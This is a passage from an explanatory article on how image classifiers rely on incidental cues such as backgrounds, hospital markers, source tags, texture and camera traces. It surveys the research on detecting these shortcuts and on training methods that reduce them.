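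The ResNet result is more surprising because a ResNet's final layer uses an average over all positions, including those that cover the background. If overwriting the background positions no longer matters even at the end, most of the jungle's effect must reach the score through the positions that cover the dog.

Several checks support the basic pattern. The pattern didn't appear when Wang and Lu overwrote randomly chosen positions, or when they used a new background of the same type as the old one. Overwriting a larger area delayed lock-in but didn't prevent it. When they tried two different replacement backgrounds for each of 2,312 pictures, the depth of lock-in differed by no more than a tenth of the network's depth in 60.3% of the pictures.

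In another test, on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, researchers erased the background information that a weighted sum could extract from a layer. A simple classifier's accuracy at identifying the type of background from the network's later activity then fell from 92.4% to 50.9%, where guessing gives 50%. Yet the network's answers were still about 28% as far from its answers for the swapped picture as they had been before the erasure. The background can therefore affect an answer even when a common method fails to detect it inside the network.

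The exact figures deserve some caution because this is a preprint and its numbers don't always agree. For example, it reports a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds of 93.8% in the main comparison and 85.4% in a later test of the same correction method.

### How people use the setting

One objection to all these experiments is that the background is legitimate evidence. People use it too, and they also do worse when it doesn't match the object.

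*The Effects of Contextual Scenes on the Identification of Objects* (Palmer, 1975) found that seeing a scene first can help or hinder people in identifying an object. Participants looked at a drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, and then saw a single object for a fraction of a second. They identified about 80% of the objects that suited the scene, such as a loaf of bread, but only about 40% of misleading ones, such as a mailbox shaped like the loaf. Without a scene, their accuracy was in between.

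In *Scene Consistency in Object and Background Perception*, Davenport and Potter (2004) showed photographs for 80 milliseconds each, followed by another image to interrupt further processing. People again identified objects more accurately in a suitable setting than in an unsuitable one. But they did best when the object had no background, perhaps because they didn't have to separate it from its surroundings.

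This last result differs from ImageNet-9, where removing the background lowered both networks' accuracy by more than 11 points. A wrong setting lowered accuracy for the networks and even more for Palmer's participants, but the participants had only a glimpse of each object. Someone who can look at a cow on a beach for a few seconds will recognise it easily, whereas an ordinary image classifier performs the same fixed calculation however long the photo is available.

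### Using the background without letting it decide

The calculations with the 200 photos show how a classifier could use the background sensibly. In that collection, grass was 19 times as common with dogs as with cats. If an animal on grass is so blurred that its shape fits a dog and a cat equally well, the probability that it is a dog is 95%. "Dog" is then the best available answer, as long as dogs and cats still appear on grass about as often as they did in the collection.

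Suppose a dog is in full view on a sofa, and its visible features are 1,000 times as common among dogs as among cats. The absence of grass favours "cat" by 19 to 1, so the odds for "dog" are 1,000/19, or about 53 to 1. The classifier still gives "dog" a probability of 98%, even though it uses the background. The trained neuron misclassified a dog on a sofa because the snout favoured "dog" by only 9 to 1, so better evidence about the animal would have helped.

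A classifier that loses accuracy on unusual backgrounds may still use the object but recognise it too poorly to outweigh the background. A background can also change the score without anything being wrong, which is a limit of Wang and Lu's 0.5 criterion.

Lynch and colleagues also accept that using context isn't always harmful. They call a cue harmful if it is enough to produce a label when the object is absent, for example if an empty meadow is labeled "cow". A classifier could avoid this error and still fail their own test, or the reverse, because every picture in that test is supposed to contain a dog. The test measures how often the classifier gives the wrong breed when the setting contradicts the visible animal.

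### Who decides what is irrelevant

In practice, the people who build a test decide which cues count as irrelevant when they choose which links between cues and labels to break. Waterbirds is a debatable case, because ducks do spend more time on water than woodpeckers, and a birdwatcher who sees a distant shape on a lake would be right to take the lake into account. Sagawa and colleagues made the background useless by placing each kind of test bird on land and water equally often. The choice is less controversial in Spawrious, because bulldogs have no natural association with the jungle.

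Wang and Lu's method measures how much a network relies on a region, but a person or another program has to mark the region first. A large effect doesn't show whether the network should rely on that region.

Whether the background is irrelevant depends on what the classifier is for. Beery and colleagues care about new locations because biologists want to train a classifier on a few cameras and use it on many others, so the rocks and bushes at the first cameras are irrelevant to them. If the biologists only used the same ten cameras, the background could make the classifier more accurate, since it indicates which species usually pass by. But if they wanted to know whether coyotes were replacing bobcats at one of these cameras, relying on the background could mislead them. The classifier would tend to label unclear photos of coyotes as bobcats, because bobcats used to be common there, and so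 would hide the change they are looking for.

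## Which other incidental cues have been found, and how?

Backgrounds are easy to suspect, because anyone who looks through the photos can see the snow or the grass. Researchers have also found classifiers that rely on small marks people overlook and on patterns too faint for people to see. Finding these cues usually takes a test designed for the purpose.

### Hospital marks on X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH X-rays.

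The performance measure was the AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

A rule that ignores the lungs and scores X-rays only by hospital, with Mount Sinai above NIH, does well by this measure. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of those without it came from NIH, so the rule ranks 0.91 × 0.80 = 73% of the pairs correctly. In another 25% of the pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital and tie. Ties count as half, so the AUC is about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or roughly 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test X-rays.

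The table shows the results for a network trained on X-rays from both hospitals.

| New X-rays from | AUC |
|---|---|
| Both hospitals, pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana University's hospital network | 0.815 |

The pooled result is much higher than the result for either hospital alone. Knowing the hospital helps to rank X-rays from different hospitals but not X-rays from the same one. The Indiana result is less certain than the others because only 39 of the X-rays from Indiana showed pneumonia.

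A controlled experiment supports this explanation. The researchers assembled training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only how common pneumonia was at each. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network did better on new X-rays from those hospitals than a network trained with equal rates, but it did no better on X-rays from Indiana.

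Zech and colleagues trained another network to predict which hospital an X-ray came from. It was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. They then mapped which parts of the image contributed most to its predictions. One was the metal token that technicians place in a corner to mark the left or right side of the body. Many other parts also indicated the hospital, so covering the token would not have removed the cue. The maps show what influenced this network, so they don't prove that the pneumonia network used the token.

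### A source tag on photos of horses

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photos. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older method that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses accurately in the usual test.

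The researchers used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a classifier's score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score. The result is an attribution map, or heat map. The dog neuron's score is simple to divide. A standing Labrador on a lawn scores 6, with 2 points from the snout and 1 each from the legs, fur, tail and grass. In a network with many layers, the method has to divide the score layer by layer, from the last one back to the pixels.

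For one horse photo, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the source of the photo. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, and it was rare enough in other photos to be good evidence for "horse". As with grass, an in-distribution test could not reveal that the classifier relied on the tag.

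Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the map by editing photos. Cutting out the tag considerably lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but hardly affected the neural network's. Adding the tag to a photo of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the map because they change only the tag.

*Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* recounts that Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was responding to tiny signals from his handler and audience. Researchers use his name for classifiers that get the right answers from incidental cues.

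Nobody can inspect thousands of maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a method called SpRAy, which groups similar maps automatically. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse photos, it found four groups:

- horses with riders
- hurdles and other riding equipment
- source tags on upright photos
- source tags on wide photos

A person still has to look at the groups and decide which ones are a problem.

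SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they checked its maps by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so a program fills in the missing strips at the edges of other photos. In aeroplane photos, these strips were usually plain blue, and the network used them as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing how the program filled the strips strongly affected the network's output.

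*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that one to three marked images, in training sets of at least 50,000, could be enough for a network to learn to associate a small pattern with a label. The researchers planted the patterns in the training images. After training, they added the pattern to test images and counted how often the probability of the associated label rose noticeably.

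### The tank detector

In a much older story, an army trains a neural network to find camouflaged tanks. The network does perfectly on test photos but fails in the field. The photographers took the tank photos on cloudy days and the photos without tanks on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather.

The tank story probably never happened. Gwern Branwen collected many versions of it in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* and found that they contradict each other on basic details, such as whether the network learned the weather or the time of day. Researchers did work on detecting tanks in photos in the 1960s, and Branwen thinks the story most likely grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked about such work at a conference. Fredkin was speculating about what the system might have learned, and nobody has produced a report showing that he was right. The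 source tag on the horse photos is a better example because Lapuschkin and colleagues documented it and tested its effect.

### A cat with elephant skin

Texture is harder to classify as intended or incidental. Wrinkled grey skin is part of what an elephant looks like, but people still call a cat a cat if it has wrinkled grey skin painted on it.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested networks on pictures made with style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. When they gave a photo of a cat the texture of elephant skin, a ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9% to "Indian elephant", and no kind of cat was among its top three labels.

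The full cue-conflict test had 1,280 pictures, each combining the shape of one of 16 categories with the texture of another. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on a category. The table covers only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
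| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The preference depends on the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photos redrawn in the styles of random paintings, it chose the shape 81% of the time. In ordinary ImageNet photos, small details are often enough to classify them. A network that could only combine evidence from 9-by-9-pixel patches had the right label among its top five for 70.0% of the photos. On the redrawn photos, the figure for a network of the same kind was only 10.0%.

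### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the cue-conflict test. The transferred textures also contain colours and pieces of outline. The textures cover the background as well as the object, so the texture category takes up more of the picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

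Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photos from the same 16 categories. They cut each photo into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt overall shape. Shuffling a 6-by-6 grid also disrupted local shape, meaning the shapes of an object's parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photos to grey. The 20 human participants chose from written category names instead of icons.

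The table shows accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original photos.

| Weakened cue | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. The results also depend on the subject matter. Networks trained on satellite images lost more accuracy when texture was weaker, and many networks trained on medical images lost more without colour.

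The disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues is smaller than the titles suggest. They claimed that networks rely more on texture than on overall shape, and the basic ResNet-50 in the table does lose slightly more from smoothing than from the 3-by-3 shuffle. How much the findings conflict depends largely on whether the contents of a small tile count as local shape or as texture. Geirhos and colleagues allow a texture to contain small shapes. Their "bottle" texture, for example, was a picture of many bottles side by side.

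The comparison also assumes that shuffling 36 tiles and smoothing surfaces do similar amounts of damage. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put different kinds of damage on one scale. They described each photo by a fixed set of measurements and calculated how well these separate the categories:

separability = spread between categories / spread within categories

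damage = 1 − separability of the altered photos / separability of the original photos

For example, if separability falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. Jiang and colleagues weakened texture by blurring the photos and shape by warping them. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which suggests they rely more on texture.

That doesn't settle the question either, because blurring also weakens edges. It reduced one of the researchers' two measures of shape to 57% of its original value. The scale also depends on measurements that people designed, so two alterations that do equal damage by this scale may not remove equal amounts of the information a network uses.

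In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) question whether the cue-conflict pictures are recognisable enough. When networks could choose from all their labels, they identified the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%. A score that only compares shape answers with texture answers doesn't show how often networks recognise either one, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

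Kim and colleagues made new pictures that show either a shape or a texture, and scored networks by how high they ranked the correct label. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.49, close to an even balance, compared with 0.77 in the cue-conflict test. But people recognise half of the chosen categories mainly by shape and the other half mainly by texture, so the balanced score is partly a result of which categories were chosen. The new test also never combines conflicting cues in one picture. A network could recognise shapes and textures equally well on their own and still label the cat with elephant skin as an elephant.

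### Patterns too faint to see

Any picture can be described as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness across the picture, and high frequencies are fine changes between neighbouring pixels. A classifier uses a frequency shortcut when it relies on a few of these patterns because they happen to occur with a particular label in the training pictures.

Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, filtered some frequencies out of images while keeping the objects recognisable to people. They trained networks on one version of a dataset and tested them on others. Accuracy differed by up to 28 percentage points between versions.

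The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on painted textures may have a related weakness. It performed better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on almost every kind of distortion except blurring, which removes high frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain unusually strong high frequencies, so the network may have learned to depend on those frequencies.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) presents evidence of even fainter cues. An adversarial example is a picture to which a program has made tiny changes so that a classifier gives a wrong answer. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that these changes contain real evidence about the label, whereas many researchers had regarded them as meaningless noise that exploits a flaw in the network. The paper calls this evidence "non-robust features" because small changes to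 the pixels can reverse it.

To test this, the researchers slightly changed CIFAR-10 photos until a trained network gave each one a randomly chosen label. The network might now classify a photo of a dog as a cat, even though it still looked like a dog. They then labelled the photo "cat" and trained a new network on a set of such photos, whose labels look random to a person.

The new network still got about 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled test photos right, compared with 10% for guessing. In another version, all photos of the same kind of animal or object received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would give wrong answers on the test photos. Accuracy was still about 44%. The faint patterns must therefore predict the labels in ordinary photos too.

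Unlike the source tag, whose link with horses is an accident of one collection, these non-robust features may be just as reliable in new photos. They count as incidental because people can't see them.

### Traces of the camera

Photos also carry traces of how people took and stored them. A vision encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Earlier work had found that these numbers can reveal the type of camera or the file compression, and *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

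Their explanation is that different subjects tend to be photographed with different cameras and settings, so the traces help to predict the label or caption. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, photos of football were taken at longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land.

Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet training photos using 22 different JPEG settings. They assigned one setting to each class and applied it to some of that class's photos, while the others received a random setting. They varied the share of photos that received their class's setting and trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the dataset.

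When compression was unrelated to the class, a simple classifier did only about as well as guessing at identifying the compression setting from the network's numbers. It did better as the link between compression and class grew stronger. Its accuracy for the network trained on unaltered ImageNet fell between its accuracy for the network with no link and for those with an artificial link in at least 20% of the photos. A strong link also lowered the network's own accuracy on the original test photos but raised it on test photos with the same link, as the grass cue did for the pugs and cats.

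The researchers also tested whether compression interfered with recognition. They classified each test photo by finding the most similar training photos. In one condition, only the training photos of the correct class had the same compression as the test photo, and in the other, only those of the wrong classes did. The gap in accuracy between the two conditions grew with the strength of the link between compression and class in training.

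Linking compression to the classes also made it easier to identify the camera's manufacturer, its aperture and whether someone had resized the photo. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the network learns to detect fine pixel patterns in general. Such patterns also help to distinguish generated images from photos.

The researchers repeated the experiment with camera settings, using three sets of 6.4 million captioned images. A stronger link between topic and camera again increased interference, but it was less clear whether the encoder's numbers contained more information about the camera.

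The natural link between compression and class in ImageNet is weak, at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the standard version and 0.067 in a larger one. Encoders trained on the larger version were more sensitive to camera and compression traces, but the two versions also differ in other ways, so the experiments with artificial links are better evidence of what causes this sensitivity.

### What attribution maps miss

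An attribution map worked well for the horse photos because the tag was visible and confined to one corner. Such a map shows where the evidence is, but not which property of the pixels matters. If it highlights a whole cat, the network may be using the cat's shape, its fur or traces of image compression. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that it is hard to tell which cues are spurious without knowing the subject. For example, a radiologist might recognise a suspicious area on an X-ray that means nothing to a programmer.

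Comparing maps from different networks can help reveal such cues. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) describes networks trained on images with artificial traces of dust, a lens or a camera sensor. Their maps differed strongly from those of networks trained on clean images, but maps from two networks trained the same way on clean images also differed somewhat. The comparison also requires a clean training set, which people don't have if they are unaware of the cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises the same concern about explanations in general.

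A map of a test photo can also miss a cue because the photo doesn't contain it. For example, when the dog neuron with the grass cue fails to detect a pug on a sofa, the pug's points come only from its legs, fur and tail, and they don't show that grass would have changed the answer.

For *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows, and put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training photos with sheep. The test photos had no squares, and the network often classified the sheep in them as cows. For one misclassified sheep, Grad-CAM, a common mapping method, highlighted mainly the animal.

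Bacha and George found the red square by tracing the decision back to the training photos. They compared the change each training photo would make to the network's weights with the change the test photo would make if it had the correct label. Training on a photo improves the answer for the test photo if the two changes are in similar directions, and makes it worse if they are in opposite directions.

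The most influential training photos showed sheep with the red square. Bacha and George then calculated which pixels in these photos affected the similarity most. The resulting map highlighted the square much more than the sheep.

In a second experiment, they trained networks on photos of dogs, ships and cars, adding a coloured square to a varying share of the dog photos. As that share increased, the networks classified more ships with the square as dogs, and the maps of the most harmful training photos focused more on the square. The networks could still recognise dogs without a square until nearly all the training dogs had one.

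Bacha and George also checked whether the highlighted pixels mattered. They kept only the most important 10% of the pixels in a training image, blanked out the rest, and trained the network for one more step on the result. On average, this helped with the related test image more than keeping a random 10% did. In both experiments with squares, the researchers had planted the cue and knew where to look, so the method has yet to be tested on an unknown cue.

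### Scores for single neurons

Other researchers look for incidental cues in a network's individual neurons. *DiG-IN* (2023) describes a method that alters a picture to make a chosen neuron more active, then maps which pixels activate it. A separate program outlines the object. If most of the map lies outside the outline, the neuron probably responds to the background.

The researchers tested this on eight neurons, four of which they considered spurious. The maps for these four lay mostly outside the object, while those for the other four were more focused on it. However, the method is designed to leave the object unchanged, so it adds material mainly to the background. This can make even a neuron for the object look more dependent on the background than it is. The method would also miss a source tag printed across a horse, because the tag would lie inside the horse's outline.

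*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) introduces a neuron spurious score, which measures how much a neuron in a convolutional network or vision transformer depends on incidental cues. These cues were only partly separate from other features, and the degree of separation varied between types of network. Switching off the highest-scoring neurons could therefore remove useful information about the object and still leave some of the incidental cue in place.

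## What makes a classifier rely less on incidental cues?

The dog neuron's grass weight depended on the training photos, the loss and the list of cues. People can make a classifier rely less on grass by changing any of these, or by using a different kind of classifier. Researchers usually compare such methods with ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, and report both average and worst-group accuracy.

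### Balancing the examples

The most direct remedy is a collection in which grass appears equally often with dogs and cats, because the neuron's grass weight then goes to 0. A designer who can't take new photos has to discard some, which shrinks the collection of 200 to 20 because it has only five dogs away from grass and five cats on grass. Waterbirds would shrink from 4,795 training pictures to 224, because it has only 56 waterbirds on land.

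The designer could also keep all the photos and count each of the 10 exceptions 19 times. The five dogs away from grass then count as much as the 95 on grass. But these 10 photos make up half of the total count, so the classifier could give a large weight to a red cushion that appears in two of them. Both methods require someone to record which photos show grass, and neither works if the collection has no exceptions.

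### Swapping backgrounds automatically

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, create the missing pictures from the existing ones:

1. A person looks at a few hundred training pictures and marks which squares of a 16-by-16 grid contain the object. For Waterbirds, one person marked 287 pictures in a little over four hours.
2. A small network learns from these marks to find the object in all the other training pictures.
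3. A ready-made program fills the hole that the object leaves in each background.
4. During training, a program resizes, rotates and moves each object and pastes it onto a random background.

The small network uses a strict threshold to cut out the object, so that little background comes with it, and a looser one to clear the background, so that no part of the object stays behind.

The program picks a class at random and then takes a background from that class, so nobody has to record what each background shows. In the collection of 200 photos, 95% of the dog backgrounds and 5% of the cat backgrounds contain grass, so half of the chosen backgrounds would contain grass whichever animal the program pastes in.

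The table shows the results on Spawrious, the set of four dog breeds in six settings, for a ResNet-50 that had already learned to classify ImageNet photos. (For the versions with pairs of breeds, the difficulty names follow the dataset's software, which differs from the original paper.)

| Version | Ordinary training, worst group | Ordinary training, average | Swapped backgrounds, worst group | Swapped backgrounds, average |
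|---|---|---|---|---|
| One usual setting, easy | 89.1% | 93.3% | 88.9% | 95.8% |
| One usual setting, medium | 34.5% | 80.8% | 72.5% | 91.5% |
| One usual setting, hard | 71.7% | 87.9% | 81.4% | 92.7% |
| Pairs, easy | 81.1% | 93.0% | 92.6% | 97.0% |
| Pairs, medium | 50.7% | 80.4% | 78.0% | 91.2% |
| Pairs, hard | 51.3% | 74.9% | 64.3% | 85.7% |

Average accuracy improved in every version, and worst-group accuracy improved in all but the easiest. However, Roder and Schweighofer used SAM 3, a large general-purpose program for outlining objects, to mark the 400 pictures instead of having a person mark them. An unusual industrial or scientific object might be harder for such a program to outline than a dog.

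Background swapping also works when no training picture contradicts the link between object and background. When the researchers removed all the pictures of birds on mismatched backgrounds from the Waterbirds training set, worst-group accuracy was 33.4% with ordinary training and 92.2% with background swapping. On their own set of generated pictures, which shows four types of vehicle in four settings, the figures were 9.5% and 87.2%.

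Marking the whole bird matters more than filling the holes with realistic scenery. Accuracy dropped sharply when the marks covered only squares entirely inside the bird, perhaps because pieces of the bird stayed in the background and still indicated the label. Marking every square that contained any part of the bird did little harm. Filling the holes with the picture's average colour instead of realistic scenery lowered worst-group accuracy by only about two percentage points.

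Background swapping only reduces a classifier's reliance on backgrounds. It would not stop the classifier from using a source tag printed across a horse or the texture of an animal's skin.

Altering the pictures without targeting a particular cue can even lower accuracy. Roder and Schweighofer also tried combining random colour changes, blends of two pictures, and patches of one picture pasted into another. In the easiest version of Spawrious, this lowered average accuracy from 93.3% to 45.8%. They suspect that such alterations make classifiers rely more on backgrounds, but they have not tested this.

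### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues, who created Waterbirds, proposed a training method called group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO). It divides the training examples into groups by label and incidental cue, then minimises the highest average loss of any group.

For the collection of 200 photos, the table compares the trained neuron with one that uses only the snout.

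| | Grass matches the label (190 photos) | Grass contradicts the label (10 photos) | All photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained neuron, loss | 0.04 | 1.54 | 0.12 |
| Trained neuron, accuracy | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Snout only, loss | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Snout only, accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Ordinary training selects the trained neuron because its average loss is 0.12, compared with 0.33 when only the snout is used. Group DRO minimizes the worst-group loss, so it selects the snout alone, which lowers that loss from 1.54 to 0.33. No other weights for these two cues give a lower worst-group loss, because the higher of the two groups' losses can't be below their unweighted average, and that average is lowest when the grass weight is 0, as in a balanced collection. Using only the snout reduces accuracy by five percentage points on photos like those in the collection.

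When training a network, Group DRO gives each group a weight and, after each step, raises the weights of the groups with the highest loss for the next step. Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks also need a stronger penalty on their parameters or shorter training. Otherwise they can memorise every training picture, including the exceptions. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so reweighting the groups has almost no effect.

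In Roder and Schweighofer's tests on Waterbirds, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 82.2% and average accuracy from 93.6% to 94.8%. It required every training picture to be labeled with its background.

The training objective can also penalise a network for relying on the wrong parts of an image. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried this for classes with few training examples, which often share similar surroundings, such as the sea behind speedboats. The researchers trained one network on equal numbers of pictures per class and another on very unequal numbers. The two networks' attribution maps were similar for common classes but differed much more for rare ones.

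One method adds a penalty when the attribution map for a rare class differs from a reference map. It builds the reference map from the same picture's maps for the common classes that the network scores highest, favouring maps that are smooth and concentrated. This requires no background labels. But an attribution map shows only where the evidence is in the picture, so a network could avoid the penalty and still rely on the wrong property of the object.

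### Retraining the final layer

In 2022, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed deep feature reweighting, which takes much less computation. People first train the network in the ordinary way. They then replace the final layer and train only the new one, keeping the network's internal features fixed, on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

The dog neuron can serve as a model of this final layer. If a network has one internal feature for snouts and one for grass, refitting the layer on balanced photos removes the weight on grass, as it did in the neuron, without changing the features.

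Roder and Schweighofer tested this method as well. Each cell of the table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy.

| Training set | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New final layer | Swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 93.6% | 82.2% / 94.8% | 90.7% / 94.3% | over 92% / 95.0% |
| Waterbirds without mismatched birds | 33.4% / 68.4% | 27.6% / 65.3% | 15.1% / 60.1% | 92.2% / 95.1% |
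| Spawrious, one usual setting, hard | 71.7% / 87.9% | 80.1% / 90.5% | 64.5% / 86.5% | 81.4% / 92.7% |
| Spawrious, pairs, hard | 51.3% / 74.9% | 47.1% / 71.5% | 39.1% / 67.7% | 64.3% / 85.7% |

In the first row, the new final layer receives the same features as the old one, yet worst-group accuracy is almost 16 points higher. The ordinarily trained network must therefore already have had features that distinguish the birds well, but its final layer gave them too little weight compared with the background.

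On Waterbirds, the new final layer lowered the worst-group error from 25.1% to 9.3%, so well over half of that error came from badly weighting features the network could already detect. Unreliable detection of the intended cue may explain some of the rest. The result may not hold for networks trained from scratch, because this network had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many birds.

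The other rows show that final-layer retraining depends on suitable examples. Without mismatched birds, there is no balanced set for fitting the new layer, and it does worse than the old one. In the Spawrious versions with pairs, no training picture contradicts the link between breeds and settings. In the hard version with one usual setting, the exceptions are all on the beach, so even a balanced set lacks combinations that background swapping creates, such as Labradors in the desert and corgis in the jungle.

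### Whitening the features

Nobody can assemble a balanced set without knowing what the incidental cue is. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) instead rescales the internal features before fitting the final layer.

The scale of a feature made no difference to the neuron's final answers in the earlier example, where doubling the grass input simply halved its weight. But that neuron had no penalty for large weights, and researchers often add one when they fit a final layer. Suppose the grass feature takes the values +5 and −5 and the snout feature takes +1 and −1. To contribute one point to the score, grass needs a weight of 0.2 and the snout needs a weight of 1. The penalty depends on the squared weights, 0.04 and 1, so it is 25 times as high for the snout as for an equal contribution from grass. For uncorrelated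 features, the general rule is

penalty = sum of (typical contribution of the feature)² / (variance of the feature)

where variance measures how widely a feature's values spread. A final layer without a penalty has the same preference if its features can separate the training examples perfectly, because gradient descent then approaches the maximum margin.

Whitening gives every feature a variance of 1 and removes the correlations between features. Standardization, which only rescales each feature separately, can still leave a smaller penalty on a cue that many features share. Suppose 50 features respond identically to grass and one responds to snouts, each with values of +1 and −1. A weight of 0.02 on each grass feature contributes one point in total, and the squared weights add up to 0.02. The snout feature needs a weight of 1 to contribute as much, and its squared weight is 1. Whitening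 turns the 50 copies into a single feature with a variance of 1, so grass and the snout incur the same penalty.

Holstege and colleagues also analyse a simulated dataset in which an incidental cue matches the label in 90% of the examples and is five times as strong as the intended one. There are twice as many noise features as examples, so an ordinary fit can use the incidental cue for most examples and memorise the exceptions from the noise. They prove what a widest-margin classifier does after whitening when such a dataset is very large. If σ² is the variance of each cue around its typical value before scaling, and r is the correlation between label and incidental cue, the typical contributions to the score are

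intended cue: (1 + σ² − r²) / ((1 + σ²)² − r²)

incidental cue: rσ² / ((1 + σ²)² − r²)

With their values of σ² = 0.01 and r = 0.8, the two formulas give 0.97 and 0.02. The strength of the incidental cue no longer appears in either formula.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points compared with fitting the final layer on unscaled features, and by 23.6 points compared with standardization. It also raised average accuracy with each group weighted equally. Whitening also helped on CelebA, a set of portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. It made no significant difference in a test with sentences, where the incidental cue was a negation such as "never".

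The method needs no labels for the incidental cue, but it assumes that the features with the largest variance are the incidental ones. If a dog filled most of every photo, whitening might reduce the dog's influence. Combining the method with final-layer retraining helped significantly only on Waterbirds.

### Letting people edit the cues

Whitening treats all features alike, whereas a person who sees a feature for grass can remove it. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described in 2020, make this possible. A network first estimates a list of named concepts, and a final layer computes the label from these estimates alone. This works like the dog neuron, except that a network fills in the ones and zeros instead of a person. If the list includes grass, the designer can set its weight in the final layer to 0.

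Someone has to choose the concepts and usually label them in the training photos. A list that is too short brings back the problem of the pug and the cat. The estimates can also depend on the background. If most snouts in the training photos appeared above grass, the network may give a higher estimate for a snout when it detects grass, and setting the grass weight to 0 doesn't change that.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues edited a classifier without choosing concepts in advance. The classifier used a language model's internal activity to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, and in its training texts every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to divide the model's activity into features, then found the features that most affected the classifier's answers. A person read the texts that activated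 each of these features and switched off the features related to gender rather than profession. The edited classifier was much more accurate on biographies in which gender did not indicate profession.

The training data did not need to include exceptions such as female professors and male nurses, because the method relied on a person's judgement instead. But the person has to recognise what a feature responds to, which is feasible for words such as "she" and harder for traces of image compression. The method also requires the incidental cue to have its own features, and in image classifiers the features for such cues are often only partly separate from those for other cues.

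### Generative classifiers

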